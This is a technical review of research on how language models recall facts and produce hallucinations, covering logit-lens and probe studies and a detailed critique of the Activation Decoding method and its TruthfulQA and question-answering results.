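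The updates that attention adds at the last position can also be projected onto the vocabulary. In GPT-2, the model's answer was the top token of such an update in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward updates. In the subject's own state at those layers, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, out of roughly 50,000 tokens. Attention therefore selects the answer from many candidates instead of copying the top-ranked one. For a score computed from the hidden states of the question's tokens, looking up the probability of a particular candidate makes more sense than listing the top tokens, because a correct answer can be present in those states but rank far from the top.

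The remaining layers determine how the extracted token compares with competing tokens. Factual tokens appear late, which is also part of the rationale for contrasting layers.

This account fits some models better than others. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early feed-forward networks in GPT-style models but finds that factual associations in Qwen-based models are concentrated more in attention.

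In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied enrichment in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B using activation patching instead of projection. One of their prompts was "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". The model still answered "German" when they froze the state of "Angela Merkel" after layer 9. It also answered "German" when they passed the name's initial embedding directly to layer 4, passed that layer's output directly to layer 8, and filled the skipped layers with states from a prompt about Bill Gates. Most facts needed several layers, often not adjacent ones, and most could also be recalled through a different, deeper set of layers. The layer where an answer first ranks highly in a projection is therefore not necessarily where the model stores the fact.

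### Errors on facts the model can recall

Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, asked why a model gets a fact wrong when it can recall the same fact in response to a different prompt. They wrote several prompts for each type of fact in CounterFact, which gave more than 30,000 prompts. They tested Llama-2-7B-chat on these and compared prompts about the same fact that led to right and wrong answers. For example, the model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics", but it continued "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is" with "not clear from the provided biographical information".

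Jiang and colleagues applied the logit lens at the last position of each prompt. For each type of fact, they found the intermediate layer where a token most often ranked first or in the top five. The table gives these peak rates, averaged over types of fact.

| Token | Ranked first | In the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, when the model gave it | 77.6% | 93.2% |
| Correct answer, when the model got it wrong | 31.3% | 56.7% |
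| Wrong token that the model produced | 68.0% | 92.7% |

When the model was wrong, the correct token usually didn't rank first at any layer, so Jiang and colleagues attribute most of these errors to a failure to extract the fact. In a minority of cases, the correct token ranked first at some layer but lost that position later, and they found that late feed-forward networks tended to push it down.

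The difference between the first two rows is large, but a detector can't use it directly because its input includes only the token the model produced, not the correct one. The relevant comparison is therefore between the first and last rows, which differ by about 10 percentage points for first place and almost nothing for the top five.

The shape of the probability curve across layers may be more useful. Under the tuned lens, the probability of correct outputs typically rose sharply around layer 20 of 32, while wrong outputs often had some probability from the earliest layers and rarely jumped. Under the logit lens, wrong outputs became visible only in the last two layers. Because wrong answers appear at different layers under the two lenses, a timing rule that works with one may fail with the other.

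Some of the contrast may also come from the kind of word the model produced. The wrong output about Isaac Barrow began with "not", a common word that a tuned lens could rank highly regardless of the question. Jiang and colleagues sorted a sample of about 200 errors by hand, and only about half named a wrong entity. The rest expressed uncertainty or were irrelevant text. A detector could do well on such data partly by distinguishing names from other words, which wouldn't help it distinguish a correct name from a wrong one, such as Olympia from Seattle.

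Jiang and colleagues built a detector by training a linear classifier on the curves. Its accuracy for Llama-2-7B-chat was 83.9% with the logit lens, 85.4% with the tuned lens and 87.9% with both. The curves therefore contain information about errors, but these results don't measure how well a training-free rule would work. The classifier was also trained and tested on the same types of fact.

### Failed enrichment and failed extraction

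A model could fail to recall a fact because the early layers never add it to the subject's state, or because attention doesn't select it. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens to separate these cases. They took about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank queries from ParaRel, a dataset with several wordings of each fact, and projected the feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token. They classed an error as failed extraction if the correct answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in at least one layer, and as failed enrichment otherwise.

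| | Llama-2 7B | Pythia 6.9B | GPT-J 6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries answered correctly | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Errors from failed enrichment | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Errors from failed extraction | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

The 1% threshold is easy to pass. It includes the 320 top-ranked tokens in Llama-2, and an answer has to be among them at only one of 32 layers. If ranks were random and independent across layers, a token would pass about 28% of the time. Ranks in a real model aren't independent across layers, but common answers such as "English" may rank highly for almost any subject. Some errors in the bottom row may therefore involve answers the model never retrieved.

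The difference between Pythia and GPT-J is also hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J has less general knowledge than newer models, but GPT-J answered slightly more queries correctly than Pythia did. The logit lens may instead decode GPT-J's early layers less well, so that some facts only appear to be missing.

Yu and colleagues tested their classification with an intervention that doesn't use projection. They added random noise to the subject's embeddings, kept the noise that made the model prefer the correct answer, and swapped individual states between the noisy and original runs. Early feed-forward outputs mattered most for errors classed as failed enrichment, while upper-layer attention outputs mattered most for those classed as failed extraction. This supports the distinction, although noise that fixes an answer may not restore the normal recall process.

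The model's final uncertainty was a poor indicator of the type of error. Yu and colleagues write that models were less certain when enrichment failed, but in their table the average entropy is slightly lower for those errors (4.54) than for extraction failures (4.76).

### When the right answer is readable but loses

Comparing the correct answer with plausible alternatives is a stricter test than a fixed rank threshold. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, did this for eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 questions per model from PopQA, a collection of short factual questions. They counted an answer as readable if its first token reached a higher probability in the middle layers than the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same type of question. For a question about someone's birthplace, the alternatives would be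 other people's birthplaces.

A substantial fraction of the answers the models failed to give were still readable by this standard. This held for the logit lens, a tuned lens and a trained probe, so a flaw in one lens is less likely to explain the result. A general preference for common answers still could.

Ruscio and Thompson explain these failures with the margin between the final logits of the correct token $a$ and its strongest rival $b$:

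$$z_a - z_b = (\bar z_a - \bar z_b) + (c_a - c_b)$$

Here $\bar z$ is the logit that a token gets from the average final state over many prompts, and $c$ is what the particular prompt adds. Suppose "Olympia" has a final logit of 1.5 and "Seattle" has 2.0, a margin of −0.5. If the average state gives them 0.4 and 1.2, the baseline contributes −0.8 to the margin and this prompt contributes +0.3. The prompt raises the logit for "Olympia" more than the logit for "Seattle", but not by enough to close the baseline gap.

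The baseline partly reflects how often a token appears in ordinary text. But removing the direction associated with frequency rarely recovered the right answer, so frequency isn't the whole explanation. When Ruscio and Thompson raised the state's support for the correct token to the level typical of successful answers, that token ranked first in most failures in most models. This is partly arithmetic, since a large enough increase will make any token rank first. Even when the first token was right, most of the full answers were still wrong. A projection score that uses only the first token may therefore overestimate how often the model could produce the correct answer.

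Ruscio and Thompson also copied states from a wording of a question that the model answered correctly into a wording that it answered incorrectly. Copying late feed-forward outputs helped the correct token, while copying late attention outputs had less consistent effects. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Yu and colleagues' emphasis on attention, because Ruscio and Thompson tested only the last quarter of the layers, and attention may extract the answer earlier.

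### Early top tokens are poor evidence of belief

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons not to treat the top token at an early layer as the model's belief before it answers. The study applied the tuned lens to four models, including Pythia 6.9B and Llama-3 8B, as they predicted the next token in Wikipedia passages. After Pythia's first layer, the top token was one of the ten most frequent tokens in more than 75% of cases, although those ten tokens made up only about a third of the final predictions. Later layers replaced about 80% of Pythia's early top tokens. Gupta and colleagues report a range of roughly 60–80% across models.

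With the logit lens, they found the opposite: rare tokens dominated the early layers. They attribute this to the logit lens failing to read early states. The top token for the same state can be "the" or an obscure word depending on the lens, so neither token should count as the model's belief.

The frequent tokens might also come from the tuned lens instead of the model. To check this, Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens with the influence of "the" reduced by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common top token in early layers. This is evidence against a simple bias from the lens's training, although the constant vector that the lens adds at each layer may still account for some of the frequent tokens.

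Factual answers appear in later layers. Correct single-token answers first reached the top rank around layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama-3, while the first token of a longer correct answer took until about layer 25 in both. This extra delay disappeared when the models recalled a wrong fact. The difference might eventually help detect errors, but it also means that a score based on how late an answer reaches the top rank has to allow for the answer's length.

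Even in the middle layers, the top token can be a default that doesn't depend on the input. When Pythia classified the sentiment of a text, "positive" scored highest on average until the last layer. A projected token is better evidence of stored knowledge if it changes with the subject of the question and if removing the token changes the answer.

### Recall is not the same as truth

Even a token that passes both tests may be false. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, and that a model can recall a misleading association in much the same way as a fact. They distinguish two kinds of wrong answer:

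- An associated hallucination relies on a strong link with the subject. An example is the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that often appears alongside his name.
- An unassociated hallucination has no such link. A model that knows nothing about a person called Brenda Johnston might say that she was born in Portland.

Cheang and colleagues sorted real errors by blocking attention to the subject's tokens and measuring how much the output probabilities changed. They called an error an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers. Their 12,293 prompts asked about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. Llama-3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

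They then compared each kind of error with the correct answers. The silhouette score in the table is near 0 when two groups overlap and approaches 1 when they are clearly separate.

| Comparison with correct answers, Llama-3 8B | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the subject's state vector, relative to correct answers | about 1 | about 0.95 in layers 10–15 |
| Silhouette score, last-position states | 0.002 | 0.397 |
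| AUROC, trained probe on last-position state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| AUROC, answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| AUROC, agreement between five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

By all of these measures, associated hallucinations look much more like correct answers than unassociated hallucinations do. Output probabilities were concentrated on a few tokens for correct answers and associated hallucinations, and spread more widely for unassociated ones. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern. The difference also affected training. When Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 to refuse one kind of error, it refused 82% of new unassociated cases but only 33% of new associated ones.

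The sorting method creates some of this similarity. It selects errors that depend on the subject more than the average correct answer does, so it's unsurprising that attention carries a strong signal from the subject in those cases. The length of the subject's state and the accuracy of the probes are better evidence of similarity, because Cheang and colleagues didn't use them for sorting. The probe's AUROC of 0.69 is well above chance, which suggests that hidden states contain some information about truth beyond whether the model is recalling something.

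In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) tested how well trained probes detect truth in realistic statements. They started from a 2023 dataset by Azaria and Mitchell, in which many false statements were implausible, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". A probe on layer 16 of Llama-2 7B classified 82.8% of those statements correctly. Servedio and colleagues then built false statements to which the model assigned about the same probability as the true ones. Accuracy fell to 74.5%, or 76.9% when they also trained the probe on the new kind of statement.

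Finally, they had the model answer each TriviaQA question ten times and kept the questions it got right about half the time. The probe's accuracy at the same layer fell to 59.4%, when guessing would give about 50%. Because the right and wrong answers come from the same questions, a probe can't succeed on this test just by detecting whether the model knows the subject.

The result therefore fits Cheang and colleagues' argument, but it doesn't show that hidden states contain no information about truth. Gekhman and colleagues' probe distinguished right from wrong answers to the same question. Part of the difference may be that Servedio and colleagues' probe read only the last token's state and was tested on questions from quiz websites that were absent from its training data.

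### How far the objection applies to projection scores

The studies by Cheang et al. and Servedio et al. relied on trained probes and other measurements of hidden states, and didn't test vocabulary projections from earlier layers. But one of Cheang et al.'s results applies directly, because a model's answer probability comes from projecting its last layer onto the vocabulary. That probability was no better than guessing at separating associated hallucinations from correct answers.

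Earlier projections read the same residual stream, so they probably share much of this weakness. If early layers enrich "Barack Obama" with "Chicago" and attention then extracts it, the wrong answer could show the same late rise as a correct one. Sharp activation by the prompt's words could also indicate a strong association instead of a true answer. Earlier layers might still help if they also contain "Honolulu", because a score could then compare the two candidates. Ruscio and Thompson's readable failures suggest that this sometimes happens, but they didn't separate associated hallucinations from other errors.

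This weakness is more serious for questions about popular subjects. Among the least popular subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views, 94% of Llama-3's answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated ones. Among the most popular, the figures were 34% and 14%. A fixed score's AUROC over a mixture of errors is the average of its AUROCs for each kind, weighted by each kind's share of the errors. With the answer-probability figures, this average is 0.80 for Cheang and colleagues' full set of errors, of which 16% were associated, and 0.75 for the most popular subjects, where 29% were. The second figure assumes that the score detects each kind of error as well there as in the full set. A high AUROC on obscure facts is therefore weak evidence that a score will detect errors about well-known people.

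## Scoring an answer by how sharply the prompt activates it

Geva and colleagues found that early layers add many related words to the hidden state at a subject's last token. Chen and colleagues used this finding to score candidate answers. They measure how strongly each prompt token activates a candidate in an upper layer, and treat the candidate as more likely to be correct if a few tokens account for most of the activation. Their decoding method, Activation Decoding, raises the probability of such candidates. With it, Llama-2 chat models gave more answers that were both true and informative, mainly because they declined to answer less often. In *DeCoRe*, Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024) later tested the method on Llama-3 models and found almost no gain.

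### The activation score

An activation score is the probability that the projected state of one prompt token gives to a candidate answer token. For prompt token $i$ and candidate $v$,

$$s(i,v) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W h_i^{(l)}\big)_v$$

In "Beats Music is owned by", for example, the score of "Apple" at "Music" is the probability that the logit lens gives "Apple" at that position. The formula for this score, like the one for the final output, leaves out the normalisation step. Chen and colleagues used LLaMA-2-7B-chat and read the states after layer 26 of 32, because they saw more activation in the deeper layers. They report similar conclusions for layers 26 to 30.

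Their first test used only the subject's last token. A candidate passed if it ranked among the top 50 of the 32,000 vocabulary tokens there. This threshold is strict, since less than 0.2% of the vocabulary can pass.

Chen and colleagues applied the test to the model's own answers to CounterFact prompts. They built one dataset by running the model on 1,000 prompts and judging the outputs by hand, discarding 636 as irrelevant text. They built a larger dataset automatically by keeping only outputs that exactly matched CounterFact's true or false answer.

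| Answers that passed the top-50 test | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by hand | 226 of 278 (81.3%) | 21 of 87 (24.1%) |
| Matched automatically | 441 of 700 (63.0%) | 120 of 325 (36.9%) |

On the hand-judged answers, passing the test would be a good reason to trust an answer, but failing it would be a weaker reason to reject one. Of the 247 answers that passed, 91% were correct, compared with 76% of all the answers. Of the 118 that failed, only 56% were wrong. The 21 wrong answers that passed may include what Cheang and colleagues call associated hallucinations.

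The automatic dataset shows a weaker difference. The table lists 700 correct answers and 325 wrong ones, but the appendix reverses these numbers. If the appendix were right and the table had its columns swapped, wrong answers would pass more often than correct ones. The appendix is probably wrong, because CounterFact's false answers start out with low probability and the model is unlikely to have produced them more than twice as often as the true ones. Correct answers also pass more often in the hand-judged results.

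### Contextual entropy

The top-50 test requires knowing which words are the subject, and ordinary questions don't mark them as CounterFact does. Chen and colleagues therefore extended the score to every token in the prompt. In their example, "Fabrizio Spada passed away in", the correct answer "Rome" has high activation scores at a few positions in the middle and upper layers, while the incorrect "Manila" becomes active only just before the output.

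Contextual entropy measures this difference. It first turns a candidate's activation scores at the $t$ prompt tokens into a probability distribution over those tokens, and then takes the entropy of that distribution:

$$\tilde P(i \mid v) = \frac{e^{s(i,v)}}{\sum_{m=1}^{t} e^{s(m,v)}}, \qquad E(v) = -\sum_{i=1}^{t} \tilde P(i \mid v)\,\log \tilde P(i \mid v)$$

Low entropy means the candidate's activation is sharp, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the candidate is correct. On the automatic dataset, entropy separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.75 at layer 26 and 0.76 at layer 28.

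They also tested whether entropy at layer 27 improves on the likelihood the model already gives its answer.

| Score | AUROC, automatic dataset | AUROC, hand-judged dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Model's rating of its own answer | 0.668 | 0.615 |
| Likelihood | 0.708 | 0.721 |
| Likelihood with layer contrast | 0.690 | 0.723 |
| Activation score at the subject | 0.716 | 0.732 |
| Likelihood with contextual entropy | 0.727 | 0.742 |

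Adding entropy to the likelihood raised the AUROC by about two points on each dataset. This small improvement could be due to chance, since the hand-judged set has only 87 wrong answers. The activation score at the subject does nearly as well by itself, so extending the calculation to the whole prompt seems to add convenience more than accuracy.

The simple top-50 test may be better on the hand-judged answers. The AUROC of a yes-or-no test is the average of the share of correct answers it accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. That average is 0.79 here but only 0.63 on the automatic dataset, so neither way of using the activation score is consistently better.

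### The decoding rule

Activation Decoding multiplies each candidate's final-layer probability $P(v)$ by a factor that shrinks as its entropy rises:

$$P'(v) \propto e^{-\lambda E(v)}\,P(v)$$

The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls the strength of the correction. Chen and colleagues apply the rule only to plausible tokens, meaning those with at least 10% of the top token's probability. Decoding can then select the token with the highest adjusted probability or use another method, such as beam search.

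The entropy covers only the tokens of the prompt, not the words the model has already written. Chen and colleagues exclude those words to avoid "deductive hallucination", presumably meaning errors that build on earlier errors. Excluding them also saves computation, because the prompt doesn't change during generation, so the program can compute the entropy of all 32,000 vocabulary tokens once and look the values up afterwards.

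As a result, each token gets the same bonus or penalty at every step of the answer. If the prompt strongly activates "Rome", the rule favours "Rome" both when the model is about to name a city and when it has already named one and is finishing the sentence. The plausibility filter reduces this problem, because "Rome" will usually have a very low probability where it doesn't fit.

### How much the printed formula can change

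Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with the question "In humans, the medical condition Hyposmia affects which of the senses?" Ordinary decoding produces "Hearing". In their diagram, "Hyposmia" strongly activates the correct answer, "Smell", and the entropy correction moves that answer into first place.

The formula as printed would rarely have this effect. Suppose the prompt has 20 tokens. "Smell" has an activation score of 1, the maximum possible, at one token and 0 at the rest, and "Hearing" has a score of 0 everywhere.

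The distribution $\tilde P$ comes from a second softmax, which works on the exponentials of the scores. The exponential of 1 is 2.718 and the exponential of 0 is 1, so the active token gets a share of 2.718/21.718, or 12.5%, and the others get 4.6% each. An even spread would give each token 5%. The entropy of "Smell" is therefore 2.953, barely below the 2.996 of "Hearing". With $\lambda = 0.5$, the rule raises the weight of "Smell" relative to "Hearing" by

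$$e^{0.5 \times (2.996 - 2.953)} \approx 1.02$$

or about 2%. If the model had given "Hearing" a probability of 40% and "Smell" 35%, "Hearing" would still win. With a more modest activation score of 0.5, the increase would be only 0.4%.

The formula also does not give the largest bonus to the sharpest pattern. If every score is either 0 or 1, the entropy falls most when about a third of the prompt tokens have a score of 1. This drop of about 0.12 raises the candidate's weight by 6% at $\lambda = 0.5$. A word with moderately widespread support would therefore gain more than a word that depends on a single name in the question.

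Prompt length also matters when comparing answers to different questions. The highest possible entropy is $\log t$, which is 2.30 for a prompt of 10 tokens and 2.48 for one of 12. This difference is larger than the biggest effect sharpness can have. If the printed formula were used alone to detect errors, it would therefore mostly measure question length. This isn't a problem during decoding, because all the candidates share one prompt.

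### What the experiments probably computed

The reported results are too large to have come from the printed formula. For the 70B model, Activation Decoding with $\lambda = 1$ cut the share of refusals on TruthfulQA from 30.0% to 15.7%. With this setting, the formula can change the ratio between two candidates' probabilities by at most about 13% at each step. A change that small could have nearly halved the refusals only if the model had been almost undecided about refusing in a large share of cases. The experiments probably used a version of the entropy with a much wider range.

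The algorithm in the paper's appendix differs from the equation. It omits the second softmax and sums $-s \log s$ over the prompt tokens, using the activation scores directly. The sum is zero both for a candidate with a score of 1 at one token and 0 at the others, and for a candidate with a score of 0 everywhere. A candidate with a score of 0.5 at one token and 0 at the others has a sum of 0.35, so the rule would penalise it relative to a word unrelated to the prompt.

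The documentation for hkust-nlp's *Activation_Decoding*, the code that accompanies the paper, lists an "entropy" mode, a "single_entropy" mode, a strength and a layer, but gives no formula for the entropy. The entropy could be computed from a softmax over the candidate's raw logits at the different prompt tokens. Logits can differ by much more than 1, so this version can distinguish sharp from even activation and would produce effects of the right size.

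The table compares the three calculations for a 20-token prompt with $\lambda = 0.5$. In the first two rows, "Smell" has an activation score of 0.5 at one token and 0 at the others, and "Hearing" has a score of 0 at every token. In the last row, the logit for "Smell" is 8 higher at one token than at the others, and the logit for "Hearing" is the same at every token.

| Calculation | Entropy of "Smell" | Entropy of "Hearing" | Effect on the weight of "Smell" relative to "Hearing" |
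|---|---|---|---|
| Printed equation | 2.988 | 2.996 | rises by 0.4% |
| Appendix algorithm | 0.347 | 0 | falls by 16% |
| Softmax over logits | 0.057 | 2.996 | rises to 4.3 times |

Implementing the equation would thus give corrections in the opposite direction from implementing the algorithm. The softmax over logits fits both the method's description and the size of its effects, but that is an inference from the results.

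The AUROC of about 0.75 may come from another version. Chen and colleagues also tried L2 normalisation, which divides the scores by the length of the vector they form, and say they used it only for visualisation. With L2 normalisation, a candidate with one active token has an entropy of 0. The axis of the paper's entropy histogram runs from 0 to 2.5, but the printed equation would place almost every candidate for a 10-token prompt between 2.18 and 2.30. The histogram, and the AUROC printed on it, therefore probably used L2 normalisation.

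### TruthfulQA scores and refusals

Chen and colleagues tested Activation Decoding on Llama-2 chat models of three sizes. Each cell in the table shows two percentage scores, first for greedy decoding and then for Activation Decoding.

| | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 62.9 → 63.2 | 66.5 → 64.3 | 68.8 → 65.7 |
| Info | 92.8 → 95.8 | 91.1 → 98.0 | 78.3 → 90.0 |
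| Truth\*Info | 55.8 → 59.1 | 57.5 → 62.3 | 47.1 → 55.7 |
| Refusals | 12.7 → 9.7 | 13.6 → 5.5 | 30.0 → 15.7 |

Truth\*Info rose by 3.3, 4.8 and 8.6 points. Chen and colleagues take the growing gains as a sign that the method has more potential in stronger models. But the 70B model also refused far more often than the smaller ones under greedy decoding, so it had the most room to improve by answering more questions.

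Nearly all of the uninformative answers in these results counted as true. With greedy decoding, 21.7% of the 70B model's answers were uninformative, and the gap between its Truth and Truth\*Info scores is also 21.7 points. The gain in Truth\*Info is therefore almost exactly the change in Truth plus the change in Info. For the 70B model, Truth fell by 3.1 points and Info rose by 11.7, which gives the 8.6-point gain. Without the rise in informativeness, the two larger models' Truth\*Info scores would have fallen.

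The method may still do more than make models answer more often, since extra answers can be false. Under greedy decoding, 60% of the 70B model's informative answers were true. If it had given informative answers 90% of the time with no gain in accuracy, Truth\*Info would have risen by 7.0 points.

| | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain expected from extra answering alone | 1.8 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
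| Remaining gain | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Total gain in Truth\*Info | 3.3 | 4.8 | 8.6 |

By this estimate, answering more questions accounts for roughly half of the gain in the 7B model and 80–90% in the larger ones. The estimate assumes that the questions a model declined were about as hard as those it answered. If they were harder, keeping the same accuracy on them would itself be an improvement.

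Chen and colleagues explain the fall in Truth similarly, suggesting that turning uninformative answers into informative ones "inadvertently" adds errors. In one of their examples, the model first declined to comment on the question "Why do British people have bad teeth?" With Activation Decoding, it answered that this was a common stereotype without evidence behind it. The same tendency to answer is a disadvantage when the model lacks the relevant facts.

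The change in refusals could come from the kind of word the rule favours. Generic openings such as "I" have little special connection with any word in the question, whereas names and technical terms are often closely tied to one. A rule that rewards sharp activation would steer the model away from "I have no comment" whether or not it could answer correctly. Chen and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

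The refusal figures also point to a problem with the judging, because refusals outnumber uninformative answers for every model in the table. Under greedy decoding, the 7B model refused 12.7% of questions, but only 7.2% of its answers were judged uninformative. Either the judge rated some refusals as informative, or the refusal count includes answers that went on to say something useful.

Multiple-choice scores avoid the issue because the model can't refuse. There the effects were much smaller:

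| | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC1 | 33.5 → 33.0 | 35.3 → 34.1 | 37.3 → 38.1 |
| MC2 | 50.6 → 51.4 | 53.3 → 53.5 | 56.3 → 57.4 |
| MC3 | 24.4 → 25.2 | 26.6 → 26.7 | 27.9 → 29.2 |

MC2 and MC3 rose at every size, but by no more than 1.3 points. MC1 fell for two of the three models, by about four and ten correct choices out of 817 questions, and rose by about seven for the third. These results give little reason to think the rule makes a model much better at telling true statements from false ones.

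A test on the base LLaMA-2 7B, which has had no chat training, is harder to interpret. When Chen and colleagues ranked the multiple-choice options by entropy alone, MC1 fell from 28.5 to 27.1, but MC2 rose from 43.4 to 61.1 and MC3 from 20.7 to 32.9. When they combined entropy with the model's probabilities at the same layer, MC3 reached only 21.2. Entropy may therefore carry information that the combined rule mostly fails to use. It may also rank the options by something unrelated to truth, such as their length, which affects likelihoods and entropies differently.

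### Short factual questions

A method tuned to TruthfulQA's misconceptions may not help with ordinary questions. Chen and colleagues also tested their method on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The table shows the percentage-point change in exact match, then in F1, compared with greedy decoding.

| | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
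|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | +2.0, +2.1 | +2.9, +1.0 | +1.2, +1.0 |
| Llama-2 13B | +1.5, +1.9 | +1.8, +4.7 | +2.8, +3.6 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.9, +4.8 | +1.4, +4.6 | +1.7, +3.7 |

Every score rose, which is stronger evidence of better factuality than the TruthfulQA results. But the largest gains are in F1, and these partly reflect how the model words its answers. On TriviaQA, the 70B model scored 73.3 on exact match and 68.4 on F1 under greedy decoding. F1 could not be lower if exact match required answers identical to the reference, because those answers have a perfect F1. Exact match must also accept longer answers that contain the reference, which F1 penalises for their extra words. With Activation Decoding, F1 rose by 4.8 points and exact match by only 0.9, so the model probably gave shorter answers more often than it corrected wrong ones.

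Mistral-7B, the only model in the paper outside the Llama family, shows the same pattern. With one choice of settings, its F1 on HotpotQA rose from 20.9 to 25.0 and its exact match from 22.8 to 25.1. On Natural Questions, its F1 rose from 27.4 to 28.6, while its exact match fell slightly from 31.3 to 31.2.

The 7B results also provide little evidence that intermediate layers are useful. According to hkust-nlp, the settings chosen for that model use layer 32, the last layer, on all three datasets. At that layer, an activation score is the probability that the model would have continued the prompt with the candidate at a given position. The gains may still show that the prompt's positions contain useful information, but that information was already available through the model's ordinary output layer.

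Chen and colleagues chose those settings by validation on each dataset. When they instead fixed them using TruthfulQA, the 7B model's exact-match gains shrank to between 0.3 and 0.6 points. The two versions of the paper also differ on one of the larger gains. The published version gives the 7B model an exact match of 22.5 on HotpotQA, while the preprint gives 21.0.

The correction doesn't seem to make the text noticeably worse. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers to general questions for grammar and coherence, ignoring accuracy. On a scale of 1 to 10, the average rose from 5.2 to 5.9 for the base 7B model and from 7.2 to 8.5 for the 13B chat model, but fell slightly for the 7B chat model, from 9.2 to 9.0.

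### Combining it with layer contrast

Layer contrast compares layers at the position where the model predicts the next token, while Activation Decoding uses one layer at many positions. Because they use different information, combining them might correct more errors than either alone. Chen and colleagues tested this on the same models, and the table gives the Truth\*Info scores on TruthfulQA.

| | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Llama-2 70B |
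|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 55.8 | 57.5 | 47.1 |
| Layer contrast | 58.5 | 60.0 | 54.3 |
| Activation Decoding | 59.1 | 62.3 | 55.7 |
| Both | 59.7 | 61.0 | 55.2 |

The combination was best only for the 7B model. The results for the larger models don't support Chen and colleagues' claim that it matched or beat the better of the two methods on the factual questions. For the 13B model, the combination scored below Activation Decoding alone on all six measures. For the 70B model, it was slightly better on three and slightly worse on three. If the methods pick up different signals, the benefit of using both is small.

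The choice between layer contrast and Activation Decoding depends partly on how a user weighs errors against refusals. With the 70B model, layer contrast gave a Truth score of 71.8% and refused 23.0% of questions, while Activation Decoding gave 65.7% and refused 15.7%. Layer contrast reduced refusals and made the answers more truthful overall, so it might be preferable where a false answer is harmful, despite its lower Truth\*Info score.

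Chen and colleagues also compared their method with inference-time intervention, which trains classifiers on labelled TruthfulQA answers and uses them to shift the model's internal states. On the 7B model, intervention had a higher Truth score (66.5%) than their method but a lower Truth\*Info score (52.5%). On the 70B model, it performed almost identically to greedy decoding on every benchmark, so it is a weak competitor at this size, and the comparison provides little evidence about whether labels would help.

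Chen and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this kind have no signal that works for every type of error. They "frequently observed" that correcting some errors created new ones, and they expect the benefit to vary between datasets and to have an upper limit. The mixed multiple-choice results are consistent with this.

### Later tests

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025) repeated the open-ended TruthfulQA test on LLaMA-2-7B-chat in *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models*. The original judge was no longer available, so they trained a replacement on a newer GPT-3 model.

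| LLaMA-2-7B-chat, new judge | Truth | Info | Truth\*Info | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 58.4 | 80.5 | 39.4 | 20.3 |
| Layer contrast | 61.9 | 86.5 | 49.0 | 14.0 |
| Activation Decoding | 55.1 | 90.5 | 46.0 | 9.7 |

Activation Decoding again raised Truth\*Info, by 6.6 points, and again the models became more informative and less truthful. Answering more questions at the same accuracy would produce about three-quarters of that gain. Layer contrast scored higher than Activation Decoding, the reverse of their order in the original paper.

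The two sets of results differ by as much as the effects of the methods. With greedy decoding, the same model scored 55.8 on Truth\*Info in the original paper and 39.4 here. A new judge can explain some of that gap, but it shouldn't affect how often the model refuses, and the refusal rate with greedy decoding rose from 12.7% to 20.3%. With Activation Decoding, the refusal rate was 9.7% both times. The larger gain here therefore seems to come partly from a weaker greedy baseline, perhaps because the two teams used different prompts. Wu and colleagues also ran the method on FACTOR, where it did better than greedy decoding on one of three subsets and worse on the other two.

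Gema and colleagues tested it on the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3-Instruct, where it mostly made no difference or did harm.

| Greedy → Activation Decoding | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 39.4 → 31.2 | 49.6 → 42.2 |
| TruthfulQA, MC2 | 55.7 → 55.3 | 70.6 → 67.6 |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 44.6 → 43.8 | 66.5 → 54.6 |
| TruthfulQA, refusals | 43.9 → 43.8 | 53.1 → 49.3 |
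| TriviaQA, exact match | 56.6 → 54.9 | 74.8 → 74.1 |
| Natural Questions, exact match | 29.0 → 28.3 | 40.1 → 40.2 |
| PopQA, exact match | 26.6 → 26.4 | 40.6 → 40.5 |

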